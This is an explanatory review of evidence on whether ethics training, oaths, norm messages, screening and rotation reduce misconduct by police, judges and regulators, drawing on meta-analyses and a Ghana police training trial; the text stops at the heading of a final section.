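# Does Ethics Training Prevent Misconduct by People in Power? The Evidence on Training, Screening and Rotation

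## Who gatekeepers are and how their misconduct is measured

A gatekeeper is someone whose approval, enforcement or judgment others need, and who can misuse that power. Police officers, judges, bank examiners and company compliance staff are gatekeepers. A driver needs the officer who stops her to treat her fairly, and a defendant needs the judge to weigh the evidence, but neither can choose a different officer or judge.

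Institutions try to keep gatekeepers honest in several ways. Ethics training, also called integrity training, is meant to make people behave honestly in office. Screening tests or vets candidates to keep those likely to abuse power from getting the post. Rotation moves officials between posts, places or cases, on a schedule or at random, so that they have less time to form corrupt ties. The main alternatives are audits and penalties, which make getting caught more likely or its consequences worse, without trying to change anyone's character.

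The UN Convention Against Corruption and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention both promote ethics training, and ISO 37001, the international standard for anti-bribery management, gives it a central role. It is hard to tell whether training works, largely because people hide misconduct and those who commit it are often the ones filling in the questionnaires used to measure it.

### Misconduct, corruption and capture

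Misconduct is any breach of the duties of an office. A police officer who hits a handcuffed prisoner out of anger commits misconduct but gains nothing by it. So does a compliance officer who clears a backlog by certifying that the firm has checked a client's source of funds when nobody has. Corruption is misconduct in which someone uses entrusted power for private gain, such as a judge taking money to acquit. The difference matters for the evidence because a course on refusing bribes has no obvious bearing on beatings, and a fall in bribery during a trial is not evidence that violence fell too.

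Most researchers start from Transparency International's definition of corruption, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain". Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues (2021), in *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, object that it oversimplifies and does not specify which acts count. Small changes in wording also affect who is covered. The World Bank's older definition refers to public office, which leaves out company employees, including compliance staff. Mugellini and colleagues count absenteeism in schools and clinics as corruption because, they argue, it steals time from the state, but they exclude politicians.

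Capture happens when a regulator drifts towards serving those it regulates, with or without bribes. Two episodes inside the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, show how different capture can be from corruption. The first was a familiar kind of corruption, with an identifiable culprit and a measurable gain. In November 2024 Robert Thompson, a former senior supervisor at the Richmond Fed, pleaded guilty to trading on confidential information from banks he helped to regulate, and to lying to his employer about the shares he owned. Prosecutors counted 69 illegal trades and about $771,678 in profit, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Federal Reserve Bank Examiner Pleads Guilty to Insider Trades* (2024).

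In 2009 the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to examine how it worked. Beim and a team of Fed managers interviewed staff and found deference to the banks, extreme passivity and regulatory capture, according to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*. One cause was that senior managers pushed for consensus, which Beim wrote could result in "a whittling down of issues or a smoothing of exam findings", as quoted in ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reported that the New York Fed later said it had taken steps to adopt Beim's recommendations, and that it categorically rejected allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Beim's findings don't involve bribes, and perhaps nobody broke a rule, so a count of offences would have missed the problem.

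### From satisfaction surveys to direct observation

Evaluators of training have measured outcomes ranging from whether participants liked the course to how they treat the public on duty. This table lists the outcomes roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | What the evaluator records | How it can improve while conduct stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants' ratings of the course | The speaker was good |
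| Knowledge | Answers to questions about rules and procedures | People learn a rule they still mean to break |
| Attitudes | Views on how wrong a practice is | Participants work out which answer the trainer wants |
| Stated intentions | What people say they would do in an imagined case | Refusing an imaginary bribe costs nothing |
| Cheating games | Lies for money in a paid task, visible only in the group average | People behave in the game and not at their desks |
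| Administrative records | Complaints, cases filed, fines, dismissals | Reporting or record-keeping changes |
| Direct observation | Conduct on duty, seen by an observer or a disguised client | Officials recognise the observer |

Zinnbauer (2023) notes in *Anti-corruption and integrity training*, a brief for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre in Norway, that one-off surveys are common among the weaker studies. One 2015 study in the brief found that people who thought their integrity training was effective were also better at solving ethical dilemmas. But conscientious employees might well rate the training more highly and solve dilemmas better even if the course had no effect. A 2017 study used a comparison group and found that training improved bank employees' knowledge of anti-corruption rules. That result is more secure, but few corrupt officials are corrupt because they don't know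 bribery is illegal, so better knowledge of the rules may not reduce misconduct.

Cheating games are an important improvement on weaker measures because participants can gain by lying. Suppose 100 officers each roll a die in private and win a prize for reporting a six. Honest reports would include about 17 sixes. If 30 officers report a six, then roughly 13 of the 83 who rolled something else have lied, or about 16 per cent, although nobody can tell which ones. Participants know that no one can catch them, so they have less reason to behave well just to impress the researcher. A randomised trial with police officers in Ghana used a cheating game as an outcome. However, lying to a researcher for a small prize differs from stopping a lorry and demanding money from the driver, and a person might do either without the other.

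Direct observation can record misconduct itself, at some expense. One method uses "mystery shoppers", people who approach officials as ordinary clients and record what happens. This suits a licensing counter but seems harder to use in a judge's chambers or in a bank examination that lasts for months.

### Why complaint counts mislead

Administrative records cost little because the organisation keeps them anyway, but they measure misconduct less directly than they appear to. The number of complaints, for example, is the number of acts multiplied by the share that people report.

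Suppose the officers of a district commit 100 acts of misconduct in a year and the public reports 20 per cent of them, producing 20 complaints. Training then cuts the acts to 70, but reporting rises to 30 per cent, perhaps because officers now tell people how to complain or because more people think complaining is worthwhile. Misconduct has fallen by almost a third, yet complaints have risen to 21. Complaints would have risen at any reporting rate above 28.6 per cent (20 divided by 70). A department could also halve its complaints without any improvement in behaviour by making its complaint form hard to find.

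A hotline might receive many complaints because corruption has risen, or only because the number was advertised. The United Nations Development Programme evaluated a project called Phones Against Corruption, which let public-sector staff file complaints by text message. Staff sent more than 30,000 texts, which produced 557 valid complaints, 234 of which involved no financial corruption. Maslen and Bergin (2026), in U4's *What works in anti-corruption*, classed the project among those with significant effects, but noted that the evaluators had counted complaints and had not measured corruption.

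Detection probability, the share of misconduct that comes to light, also varies with the offence. Mugellini and colleagues distinguish extortionary corruption, where a citizen must pay for a service she is entitled to, from collusive corruption, where both sides gain, as when an unqualified builder buys a permit. The citizen has a grievance and may report it, but the builder has good reason to keep quiet, and the building's future users do not know that he bought the permit. Complaint data therefore tend to miss collusive deals that harm third parties.

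A control group solves this problem only if reporting changes equally in the trained and untrained groups, and training may itself change reporting in the trained group alone. This could affect the results of a well-known study of police training in Chicago, since corrected, which used complaints as one of its main outcomes. A safer method is to keep detection constant by sending the same mystery shoppers or auditors to both groups.

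### Trials, natural experiments and people who do not turn up

Misconduct can fall after a training programme for unrelated reasons, such as a scandal or a new chief. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the programme. If the groups are large enough, they will start out much alike in honesty, temper and other traits, so a later difference too big to be chance must come from the programme. In a natural experiment, an administrative rule or accident makes the random assignment instead of the researchers. Maslen and Bergin list one example by the economist Axbard, who used the random assignment of corruption cases in Indonesia to study what happens after convictions.

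Natural experiments often let researchers observe serving officials doing their real work over many years, which trials seldom do. But the findings rest on the assumption that the accident that created the comparison was unrelated to how people would have behaved anyway, and this is sometimes a large assumption.

In trials, some people assigned to a course never attend. Officers who attend an ethics session probably already differ from those who don't, so comparing attenders with everyone else would be misleading. Researchers therefore compare everyone assigned to the course with everyone not assigned, regardless of who attended. The difference in outcomes between the two groups is called the intention-to-treat effect.

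If half of the people assigned to a course attend it, and the assigned group improves by an average of 0.1 on some scale relative to the control group, then the attenders' average gain is 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. This assumes that the course did nothing for the absentees. If attenders pass on what they learned and the absentees improve by 0.05, the attenders' gain is only 0.15, since half of 0.15 plus half of 0.05 is 0.1. Which figure to use depends on the decision. A police chief deciding whether to buy the course should look at 0.1, because some of next year's officers will skip it too.

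### What the reviews have found

Gans-Morse, Borges and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing bureaucratic corruption*, reviewed 260 studies from across the social sciences and found favourable evidence for audits. They judged the evidence on staff rotation and educational campaigns insufficient, and called integrity screening "all but unstudied". Their educational campaigns included publicity aimed at the general population, so that rating covers more than ethics courses.

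Evaluations by development agencies add little evidence. U4's *Evaluating anti-corruption interventions* (2024) collected 91 evaluations that aid agencies and civil society groups published between 2010 and 2023. Four covered education or training and three covered the police. Only 17 of the programmes had clear evidence that their organisers had written down in advance how the programme was supposed to work.

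Zinnbauer found 24 empirical studies of training from 2013 to 2023, along with a few overviews. Most do not describe the course in detail, and those that track effects rarely do so for more than a year and a half. The missing detail matters because an earlier review of 95 business ethics programmes found 41 different theoretical approaches, so evidence can hardly show that training in general works. Zinnbauer is still fairly optimistic. He describes a solid evidence base that goes well beyond proof of concept, and cites police studies in India and Mexico that found effects on conduct, though he adds that many studies, mainly older ones, had mixed or inconclusive results.

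None of the 24 set out to test whether training lowers corruption across a population, as measured by bribery rates, for example. Zinnbauer suggests that the question may be too general to test rigorously, but this seems too generous to the field. In a Brazilian trial reviewed by Mugellini and colleagues, Zamboni and Litschig measured the share of audited procurement money involved in corruption when the risk of an audit rose. In principle, researchers could audit trained and untrained offices in the same way. Until they do, the optimism rests mostly on outcomes that precede corruption or serve as proxies for it.

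The later U4 review covers all anti-corruption measures. Of 55 publications from 2021 to 2025, Maslen and Bergin classed 20 as finding significant effects and 29 as finding them under limited conditions. Three found insignificant effects, and three found that the measure backfired. The share with at least partly favourable results, 49 of 55, is high enough that it should arouse suspicion in any field, and especially in this one.

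A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but the effect may be small, and the measure may not have caused it. Several of the 20 are correlations between countries' policies and their scores on corruption indices, which record the opinions of experts. Maslen and Bergin say they did not assess the validity of each study. They also gave priority to work that was published in established journals and had multiple citations. This filter is sensible, but it may favour positive findings because null results are harder to publish. Their scoring also favours positive findings. A significant result earns 2 points, a conditional one 1, an insignificant one 0 and a harmful one −1, so a measure with one significant result and one harmful one averages 0.5 and appears mildly helpful.

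Even fewer of the U4 review's entries concern ethics training. The review lists four entries under integrity and ethics, three of them "significant". One of these is a laboratory game in which a computer played the bureaucrat. Another is an observational study of 76 students, in which those who regarded integrity as non-negotiable were less willing to take bribes. That is a finding about character, and the study involved no anti-corruption programme. Only the third concerns ethics training, for police officers in Bangladesh, and its results are preliminary figures from a presentation. No final report seemed to have appeared by March 2026. The review has one entry on rotation, a laboratory experiment.

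Mugellini and colleagues applied a much stricter standard in their review for the Campbell Collaboration, which included only randomised studies. They pooled 308 estimates from 29 studies. On average the measures reduced corruption slightly, with a partial correlation of about −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring that figure shows that the measures account for about half of one per cent of the remaining variation in corruption. The estimates also differed far more than chance would explain, so the average does not describe any particular measure very well.

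The review's best-known conclusion is that control and deterrence, such as audits and fines, reduce corruption more than organisational and cultural reforms do, but this result depends on the statistical model. The advantage of deterrence is clear in the multilevel model, which allows results to vary both between and within studies (coefficient −0.113, p = 0.008), but disappears in the review's other main model (0.003, p = 0.92). The review also finds, in both models, that combinations of measures work better than single ones.

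Twenty-five of the 29 studies took place in laboratories, and around 70 per cent used university students. The review included only randomised studies, which ruled out natural experiments, where the subjects are more likely to be actual officials. Mugellini and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory session may be too short for cultural measures to show their effect. The moral education tested was typically something like a message about professional identity, which researchers in Burundi gave to public servants before a bribery game. The public servants demanded fewer bribes but seemed no less ready to accept them. A more basic problem for judging ethics training is that none of the 29 studies appears to have tested a course for serving officials, so the review cannot show whether audits work better than ethics courses.

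## What ethics training is supposed to change

The reviews do not settle whether a course can make serving officials more honest, so it helps to ask what would have to be true for one to do so. Consider a traffic officer who stops overloaded lorries. The fine is $200. Several times a week he takes $20 in cash instead and waves the driver on, and he could recite the rule he is breaking. The case for sending him on an ethics course rests on five premises:

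1. Misconduct comes partly from ignorance, inattention or weak commitment to the duties of the office.
2. Training alters these.
3. The change lasts.
4. The change governs conduct when money, fear or loyalty pull the other way.
5. The organisation does not undo it.

The argument needs all five premises, and if each is only partly true, the course may prevent little misconduct. As an invented example, suppose that half of a force's misconduct comes from causes that training could reach, and that a course removes the cause in 40 per cent of those cases. Half of that gain lasts the year, half of what lasts holds up against temptation, and the organisation leaves 80 per cent of the remainder intact. The course then prevents 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of all misconduct. If the course is cheap, it might still be worth buying. But good evidence for one or two of the premises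 isn't enough to support the conclusion.

Premise 1 is clearly true of some misconduct. A new bank examiner may not realise that she has to declare a job interview with a bank she supervises. The premise is harder to apply to the traffic officer. He isn't ignorant, and inattention is a poor explanation for something he does several times a week while watching for inspectors. The remaining explanation is weak commitment, meaning that he may well care about honesty, but not enough to give up the money.

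### Four targets for a course

Rules training tells people what the law and the code of conduct require. It should help the examiner, but not the traffic officer, who already knows the rules. If the lesson also covers penalties he had underestimated, it works as a threat. A study of an ethics exam for American financial advisers, covered later, tests rules training.

Other courses teach people to recognise ethical problems. Participants discuss cases where the problem is easy to miss, such as an examiner who softens a finding because the bank's staff are pleasant and overworked. This training suits regulatory capture better than bribery, because an examiner can come to share a bank's point of view without consciously deciding to.

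Training in professional identity is meant to build commitment. Trainers encourage officers to think of themselves as members of a profession whose standards they would be ashamed to break, as in a police programme in Ghana. This looks like the best match for the officer with the $20 if he already believes a good policeman wouldn't take it, though officers in some forces may not believe that.

A course can also try to change what people believe about their colleagues. An officer who thinks everyone takes bribes may feel foolish for refusing and may expect no one to back him. An article from SIOP, the American society for industrial and organizational psychology, describes a related type of course that explains how organisational culture can produce unethical behaviour. The article distinguishes this from training that teaches only compliance.

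### What the meta-analyses measured

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Two meta-analyses cover business ethics, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) and a successor by Medeiros and colleagues (2017). *Evidence Review on Anti-Corruption Education* (Winters, 2022) summarised the successor for the US aid agency USAID. Two more cover research ethics, one by Watts and colleagues (2017) and the other in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022).

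All four express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect of 0.3, the average trained person scores higher than about 62 per cent of untrained people.

| Meta-analysis | Subject | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waples and colleagues | Business ethics | 25 | 0.29 |
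| Medeiros and colleagues | Business ethics | 46 | 0.30 |
| Watts and colleagues | Ethics in the sciences | 66 | 0.78 for knowledge, 0.25 for moral judgment |
| Katsarov and colleagues | Research integrity | 30 | 0.52 |

These are not four independent confirmations. The two business reviews share 12 studies, and the two research reviews share 13.

Waples and colleagues give a range of −0.53 to 1.11 around their average effect. Winters seems to misread this range in concluding that the average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The range is the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the effects (0.42), so it describes how much the effects vary. Dividing 0.42 by the square root of 38, the number of effects, gives a rough standard error for the average, which puts the average between about 0.16 and 0.42. The average effect is probably real. But if the effects follow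 a bell curve, about a quarter of them fall below zero, so a department buying a course can't assume it will get the average effect.

Training does change test scores, which gives premise 2 fair support, but studies have rarely measured behaviour. A 2016 review by Steele and colleagues, which Winters also summarises, covered 243 studies of ethics training and found 617 outcome measures. Nineteen of them, or 3 per cent, were behavioural, and none recorded any change in the organisation where the training took place.

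Even results labelled "behaviour" often measure something other than conduct. Waples and colleagues define ethical behaviour as choosing the ethical action in a test, so nobody observed any misconduct. Their effect of −0.86, the most alarming in this literature, would mean that training makes people much worse, but it comes from only two effects and 251 people. Katsarov and colleagues include planned behaviour and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability to act) in their category, and a corrupt officer could score well on both. They found the most encouraging effect on behaviour, an average of 0.69, which is higher than for knowledge or judgment but rests on only five effects and 121 people.

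Medeiros and colleagues found that ethics training had an average effect of 1.10 on behaviour and decision-making in professional settings, compared with 0.35 in academic ones, and recommended focused workshops for professionals. This result bears most directly on gatekeepers, who are working professionals, but only five of the 46 studies took place in a professional setting. People who sign up for a workshop may also be keener than those whose chief sends them. Waples and colleagues found an effect of 0.57 for voluntary instruction and 0.28 for mandatory instruction. The figure for courses run for compliance purposes was 0.12, but it is based on only two effects and 64 people and could easily be wrong.

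Watts and colleagues found that longer ethics courses had smaller effects, although one would generally expect more instruction to improve judgment more. The average effect was 0.61 for courses under eight hours and 0.39 for those of sixteen hours or more. Katsarov and colleagues suspected that this was because short courses tend to test knowledge, which is easier to raise than the moral judgment that long courses tend to test. But their figures for judgment alone also fall with course length, from 0.85 for courses under five hours (only three effects) to 0.20 for those over twenty. Attitudes, ethical sensitivity and behaviour, which they pooled, did improve more in the longest courses. This is not the pattern one would expect if training worked through a single, well-understood mechanism.

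Katsarov and colleagues also compared teaching methods. Applying a code of ethics was associated with larger gains in knowledge but not in judgment. Courses in which learners worked out how they themselves would handle a problem, including its emotional side, averaged 0.63 on judgment, against 0.13 for courses that discussed cases purely intellectually. To influence the traffic officer, a police force should probably spend less time on the code and more on having him rehearse refusing money from an insistent driver.

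### How long the change lasts

Premise 3 has much weaker support. Winters describes one of the few studies that followed officials over time. In it, Van Montfort, Beck and Twijnstra (2013) compared civil servants in Dutch cities that took part in integrity training with those in cities that did not. Attitudes improved in one of the two trained cities in the short term, but in neither in the long term.

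The evidence is similar in other fields. *Preventing misconduct and promoting integrity in research and publication*, a 2016 review from Cochrane, a network that reviews health care evidence, covered 31 studies with 9,571 participants. It found very low quality evidence that integrity training had some effect on attitudes, with minimal or short-lived effects on knowledge. In medicine, *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* lists 26 studies, of which eight measured anything months or years after the course. Only one had a control group, measurements before and after the course, and a later follow-up.

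Plagiarism is real misconduct, and studies of it are the one partial exception to the lack of conduct data. According to Cochrane, practical training generally reduced plagiarism, though not in every study, particularly when it used software that matches a student's text against published sources. But students who have watched the software find copied sentences have also learned that their teachers can catch them, so the training may have worked partly through fear of detection. The review found no studies of training against fabricating or falsifying data, the offences closest to an officer's false report.

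### Reminders and oaths

If the effect of a lesson fades, an obvious remedy is to give the lesson just before the decision. The effect then needs to last only a few minutes, so premise 3 hardly matters.

Mazar, Amir and Ariely published the best-known experiment on this idea in 2008. Participants wrote down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then searched grids for pairs of numbers adding up to ten, and some of them could exaggerate their scores for money. Among those who could exaggerate, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solved grids on average than people who had recalled books. Mazar and colleagues argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder lowers that limit. If so, a good deal of dishonesty would come from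 inattention, and even a few minutes of ethics training would be well worth the time.

The result did not replicate. In 2018 Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues published 25 replications with 5,786 participants, all following a protocol fixed in advance. In the main analysis of 19 replications, people who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books, a difference well within what chance would produce.

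A second famous result fared worse, and the journal retracted the paper that reported it. In that 2012 paper, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before starting, than at the bottom. One of their experiments used the mileages that customers declared to a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers and two others published six new experiments that failed to find the effect. The following year Data Colada, a blog on research methods, showed that the insurance mileages were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 with none higher, unlike real drivers' mileages, and concluded that someone had fabricated the data.

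Honesty oaths have done better in a much larger test. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) had 44 researchers propose and select 21 oaths. More than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States then took one of the oaths, or none, and played an online game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion.

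This is the best evidence for premise 1 in this literature. An oath changes neither the gain from cheating nor the chance of getting caught, so if some wordings reduce cheating, some of the cheating must have come from inattention or weak commitment. (Some players may have cheated less only because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to, but they gave up real money by doing so.) But the effect depends heavily on the wording. Eleven of the oaths made no significant difference, and neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. A ministry that drafts its own oath therefore cannot be sure it will work, though trying one costs little.

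If 8.5 points is nearly half of all evasion, then evasion without an oath must have been below 20 per cent. The players were mostly honest people tempted by small sums, unlike the traffic officer, who already takes money from strangers every week.

He has probably sworn an oath, too. Police officers and judges commonly take one on entering office, and IESE's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the MBA Oath and the Dutch Banker's Oath as examples from business. But people take such oaths once, perhaps years before they are tempted, whereas Zickfeld and colleagues' players took theirs just before playing. The British Psychological Society's Research Digest quotes the researchers as calling honesty oaths "low-key, cost-effective interventions". That seems fair for a tax return, where the oath can be printed on the form, but it is harder to see who would administer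 one at the roadside.

### Messages about what other people do

Injunctive messages about norms tell people what they ought to do or what others approve of, while descriptive messages tell them what people actually do. In *Can Norm-Based Information Campaigns Reduce Corruption?* (2025), Erlich and Gans-Morse tested both kinds in survey and laboratory experiments in Ukraine. Injunctive messages had consistent but small and temporary effects. Descriptive messages saying that corruption was declining had larger and longer-lasting effects, but only among people who believed them. Both kinds worked better on younger people.

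Other researchers have found that such messages can do harm. Winters cites an experiment by Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) in which hearing messages about corruption made people more likely to pay a bribe in a game. He also describes studies by Denisova-Schmidt and colleagues in Russia and Ukraine, where students who said they did not cheat became more tolerant of corruption after receiving information about it. One explanation is that a campaign against corruption also shows people how common it is, and those who had been honest conclude that they are in a minority. Erlich and Gans-Morse found no sign that either type of message backfired. The risk may therefore depend on the wording and the audience, and a force would do well to test its message at a few stations before using it everywhere.

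These findings suggest a limit on any course that tries to change what officers believe about each other. Suppose the traffic officer thinks that nine in ten of his colleagues take bribes. If the true figure is three in ten, a trainer can tell him so, and he may feel less foolish about refusing. But if he is right, the true figure confirms what he thought, and a false one will probably fail because he works with these people and knows what they do. Norm messages should therefore work best in organisations that are cleaner than their members believe, and worst in the most corrupt organisations, where the need is greatest.

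### When money, fear or loyalty pull the other way

The evidence makes premise 1 credible for minor dishonesty among mostly honest people. It supports premise 2 for what people know and how they reason about ethical problems, but gives little reason to believe premise 3. Premise 4 has had almost no direct test, because nearly all the outcomes measured are written answers.

Winters describes one study that comes closer. In Mayhew and Murphy (2009), accounting students played a game in which they could gain by misreporting. Students who had been through an ethics programme misreported less than others when the players' choices would become public, but the two groups behaved alike when the choices stayed private. Students were not randomly assigned to the programme, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, the natural reading is that the programme taught students what other people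 would disapprove of but did not change their own willingness to cheat.

If that is right, training would do little to prevent a bribe that only the officer and the driver know about. It might be more useful alongside audits or body cameras, when an officer expects someone to see what he does. That would fit Mugellini and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that combinations of anti-corruption measures work better than single ones.

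Teaching people to reason about ethics might also help them find excuses. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an exercise that failed to deter researchers and, if anything, tended to make them rationalise. It also cites work in which training left researchers overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems. Similarly, a traffic officer who has attended a seminar on moral dilemmas might justify taking a $20 bribe as kinder than imposing a $200 fine that would cost the driver a week's wages.

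The games, such as online tax games, involve small amounts of money but no fear or loyalty. Suppose the officer splits the $20 with his partner. To stop taking the money, he has to refuse it in front of a man he depends on in a fight, who will then wonder whether the officer plans to report him.

Premise 5 has even less support, because Steele and colleagues found no organisational outcomes in 243 studies. If the officer's sergeant expects a share of the bribes every Friday, an officer who comes back from the course reformed has nothing to hand over. The sergeant can move him to a desk and give the road to someone who will keep collecting. Drivers then pay as before, even though the course fully reformed the officer.

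Advocates reasonably reply that everyone at a station, including the sergeant, should be trained together, so that the course changes the organisation as well as its members. Researchers could test this by training whole stations in some districts and scattered individuals in others, leaving a third group untrained, and sending the same disguised drivers past all of them for a year or two.

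## Anti-corruption training for police

Researchers in Ghana planned a similar trial. They would train traffic officers in some districts but not others, then ask minibus drivers what bribes they paid and put decoy passengers on the buses to record police stops. The pandemic stopped the bus surveys, which left a phone survey, a cheating game and patchy police records. Even so, *Proud to Belong* (Harris, Borcan and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best test so far of whether an ethics course can make police officers more honest.

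About 59 per cent of Ghanaians think most or all police officers are corrupt, and about a third of those who deal with the police have to give a bribe, a gift or a favour. A traffic officer who catches a speeding driver can let the driver go with a warning. Otherwise the officer takes the driver to the district traffic office, files a case and may send it to court, where a judge sets the fine. Bribery can occur at any of these steps.

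### Two days as an "Agent of Change"

The course focused on officers' commitment and their beliefs about colleagues, and spent little time on rules. Bruno Schettini, a former inspector in Brazil's highway police and a member of the research team, taught every session. On the first day, officers of all ranks described a favourite childhood toy, then explained why they had joined the police and what kind of officer they had hoped to be. In groups of five, they compared the officer they had hoped to be with the average officer today. They also discussed cases, such as one in which an influential driver phones the officer's supervisor to get out of a drug search.

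The second day, a week later, was meant to give the officers a shared identity as "Agents of Change". They worked together blindfolded or with an arm tied, and watched a film about how Schettini's own force had turned against corruption. Each wrote down a goal to keep in his or her wallet, and the day ended with a group dance modelled on the Māori haka. Schettini sent reminders to the trainees' WhatsApp groups about once a month for six months. The police gave trainees a certificate and a lapel pin at a ceremony in December 2019. The programme did not reward or penalise officers for their conduct.

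Greater Accra has 33 districts with traffic police. The researchers left out the headquarters district, whose 200 or more officers work all over the region, and randomly chose 21 of the other 32 for training. About half of the traffic officers in those districts attended in April and May 2019, while the rest were on road duty. The police said the duty rosters were random, but the researchers could not get the rosters to check, and the officers who attended were slightly younger and more junior. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem because it compares officers in the chosen districts with those in the other districts, regardless of attendance.

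The researchers surveyed 479 officers in late 2018. In December 2020, about 20 months after the course, they reached 412 of these officers by phone, of whom 271 were in the districts chosen for training and 141 were in the comparison districts. The interviewers did not mention the course.

### Four coin flips

At the end of the call, each officer tossed a coin four times in private and told the interviewer how many tails had come up. Officers received 10 cedis for each tail they reported. Their wage was about 12 cedis an hour, so claiming four tails paid more than three hours' wages.

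If officers tossed a fair coin four times and reported honestly, they would average two tails, and 31 per cent (5 in 16) would report more than two. In the comparison districts, officers reported an average of 2.55 tails, and 61 per cent reported more than two.

About 21 of the 141 officers there reported four tails, when chance alone would produce about nine. So perhaps nine of the 21 were telling the truth, but nobody can tell which ones. An officer who tossed no tails and claimed two would also go unnoticed, because two is a common result.

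The results in this table are adjusted for officers' earlier answers and characteristics. The survey results are in standard deviations. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. The researchers raised their p-values because testing many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely.

| Outcome after 20 months | Effect of assignment to training | Estimated effect on those who attended | Corrected p-value for assignment |
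|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tails reported | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.44 |
| Reported more than two tails | −11 points | −23 points | 0.10 |
| Reported exactly three tails | −8 points | −17 points | 0.08 |
| Relationship with citizens | +0.16 | +0.34 | 0.15 |
| Values and identity | +0.15 | +0.32 | 0.22 |
| Monitoring of subordinates | +0.15 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Reporting of misconduct | +0.10 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
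| Perceived corruption | +0.07 | +0.14 | 0.48 |

The evidence that training reduced cheating comes mainly from the fall in reports of exactly three tails. Harris and colleagues describe the effect of being assigned to training as 18 points in their text, but their table gives that figure as the unadjusted estimate for officers who attended. Neither this fall nor the fall in reports of more than two tails is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Reporting exactly three tails is also an odd measure of dishonesty, because an officer who switched from claiming three tails to claiming four would count as an improvement.

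The average number of tails reported is a better guide to the total amount of lying, and it changed little. Officers in the comparison districts claimed an average of 0.55 more tails than honest officers would, and assignment to training cut this excess by only 0.08, or about 14 per cent. Before adjustment, reports of three tails fell by 8.5 percentage points and reports of four by about 3.4. If all of those officers had reported two instead, the unadjusted average would have fallen by 0.15. It fell by 0.10, so reports of none or one must also have become rarer. That could be chance, or some officers may have kept lying but told smaller lies.

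Other comparisons favour the course. Officers who attended were 17 percentage points less likely to report more than two tails than officers in the comparison districts (corrected p = 0.058), while their untrained colleagues in the same districts did not cheat any less. If the rosters were random, this is fairly good evidence that the course had an effect. Adding 133 headquarters officers to the comparison group also strengthens the game results, although their district was not randomised. But the trial was small, and the researchers calculated in their AEA RCT Registry entry, *Strengthening Professionalism and Accountability within the Ghana Police Service* (2019), that they could reliably detect only a fall in lying of 30 per cent or more. The course probably reduced cheating somewhat, but the trial can't establish by how much.

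### What officers said about the job

Harris and colleagues conclude that officers' values and attitudes towards citizens showed lasting improvement. The table supports this conclusion less strongly than it supports the game results, because no survey result is significant after correction. The values score is also an odd mix. Officers gained points for naming honesty and professionalism as important qualities, but also for saying that the best remedy for corruption is to educate the public about its evils, an answer a corrupt officer could easily give.

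The course produced no robust change in how officers reported misconduct, how they monitored their subordinates, or how much corruption they saw around them. The last result is hard to interpret, because a course might reduce bribery and also make officers quicker to notice it. The first two matter more, because a course meant to produce agents of change should make officers more willing to act against corrupt colleagues, and there is little sign that this one did.

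Values improved only among the roughly 60 per cent of officers who had joined to serve the community, although the difference between them and the other officers could be due to chance. Harris and colleagues infer that this motivation is difficult to instil in people who never had it. If they are right, the course would be least useful in a force that mostly attracts people who want bribes.

### On the road

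Instead of the bus surveys, the researchers obtained monthly district records of cases filed, cases sent to court, convictions and fines from January 2017 to December 2021. For 15 of the 32 districts, the police had combined trained and untrained areas or added areas outside the study. That left 17 usable districts, 13 in the training group and only four in the comparison group.

Before the course, officers in the comparison districts each filed 0.19 cases a month, or about one every five months. In the three months after the course, monthly filings per officer rose by 0.26 more in the training districts than in the comparison districts. Monthly fines per officer rose by 126 cedis, against an earlier average of 65. The extra fines lasted about six months, but the rise in filings was no longer clear after three. Over the whole follow-up period, the course had no detectable effect on any of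 the four measures.

These are large percentage gains from a very small base. The 13 training districts had roughly 220 officers, so the rise is about 56 extra cases a month. A few commanders happening to run a campaign against speeding could have produced that, which is hard to rule out with only four comparison districts. The p-values, adjusted for the small number of districts, are between 0.07 and 0.09.

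Even a real rise in filings is only indirect evidence of fewer bribes, because an officer who sees an offence can file a case, take money or do nothing. Suppose an officer sees 100 offences in a month, takes 60 bribes, ignores 39 offences and files one case. After the course he files 11 cases. If the ten extra cases are for offences he would otherwise have ignored, he still takes 60 bribes. He might even take more, because a driver who knows he files cases has more reason to pay. Some officers also extort money from drivers who have done nothing wrong, and those drivers never appear in the records.

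Nearly all the extra cases went to court and ended in conviction, so officers don't seem to have filed them just to demand bribes from drivers for dropping them.

### Why the gains faded

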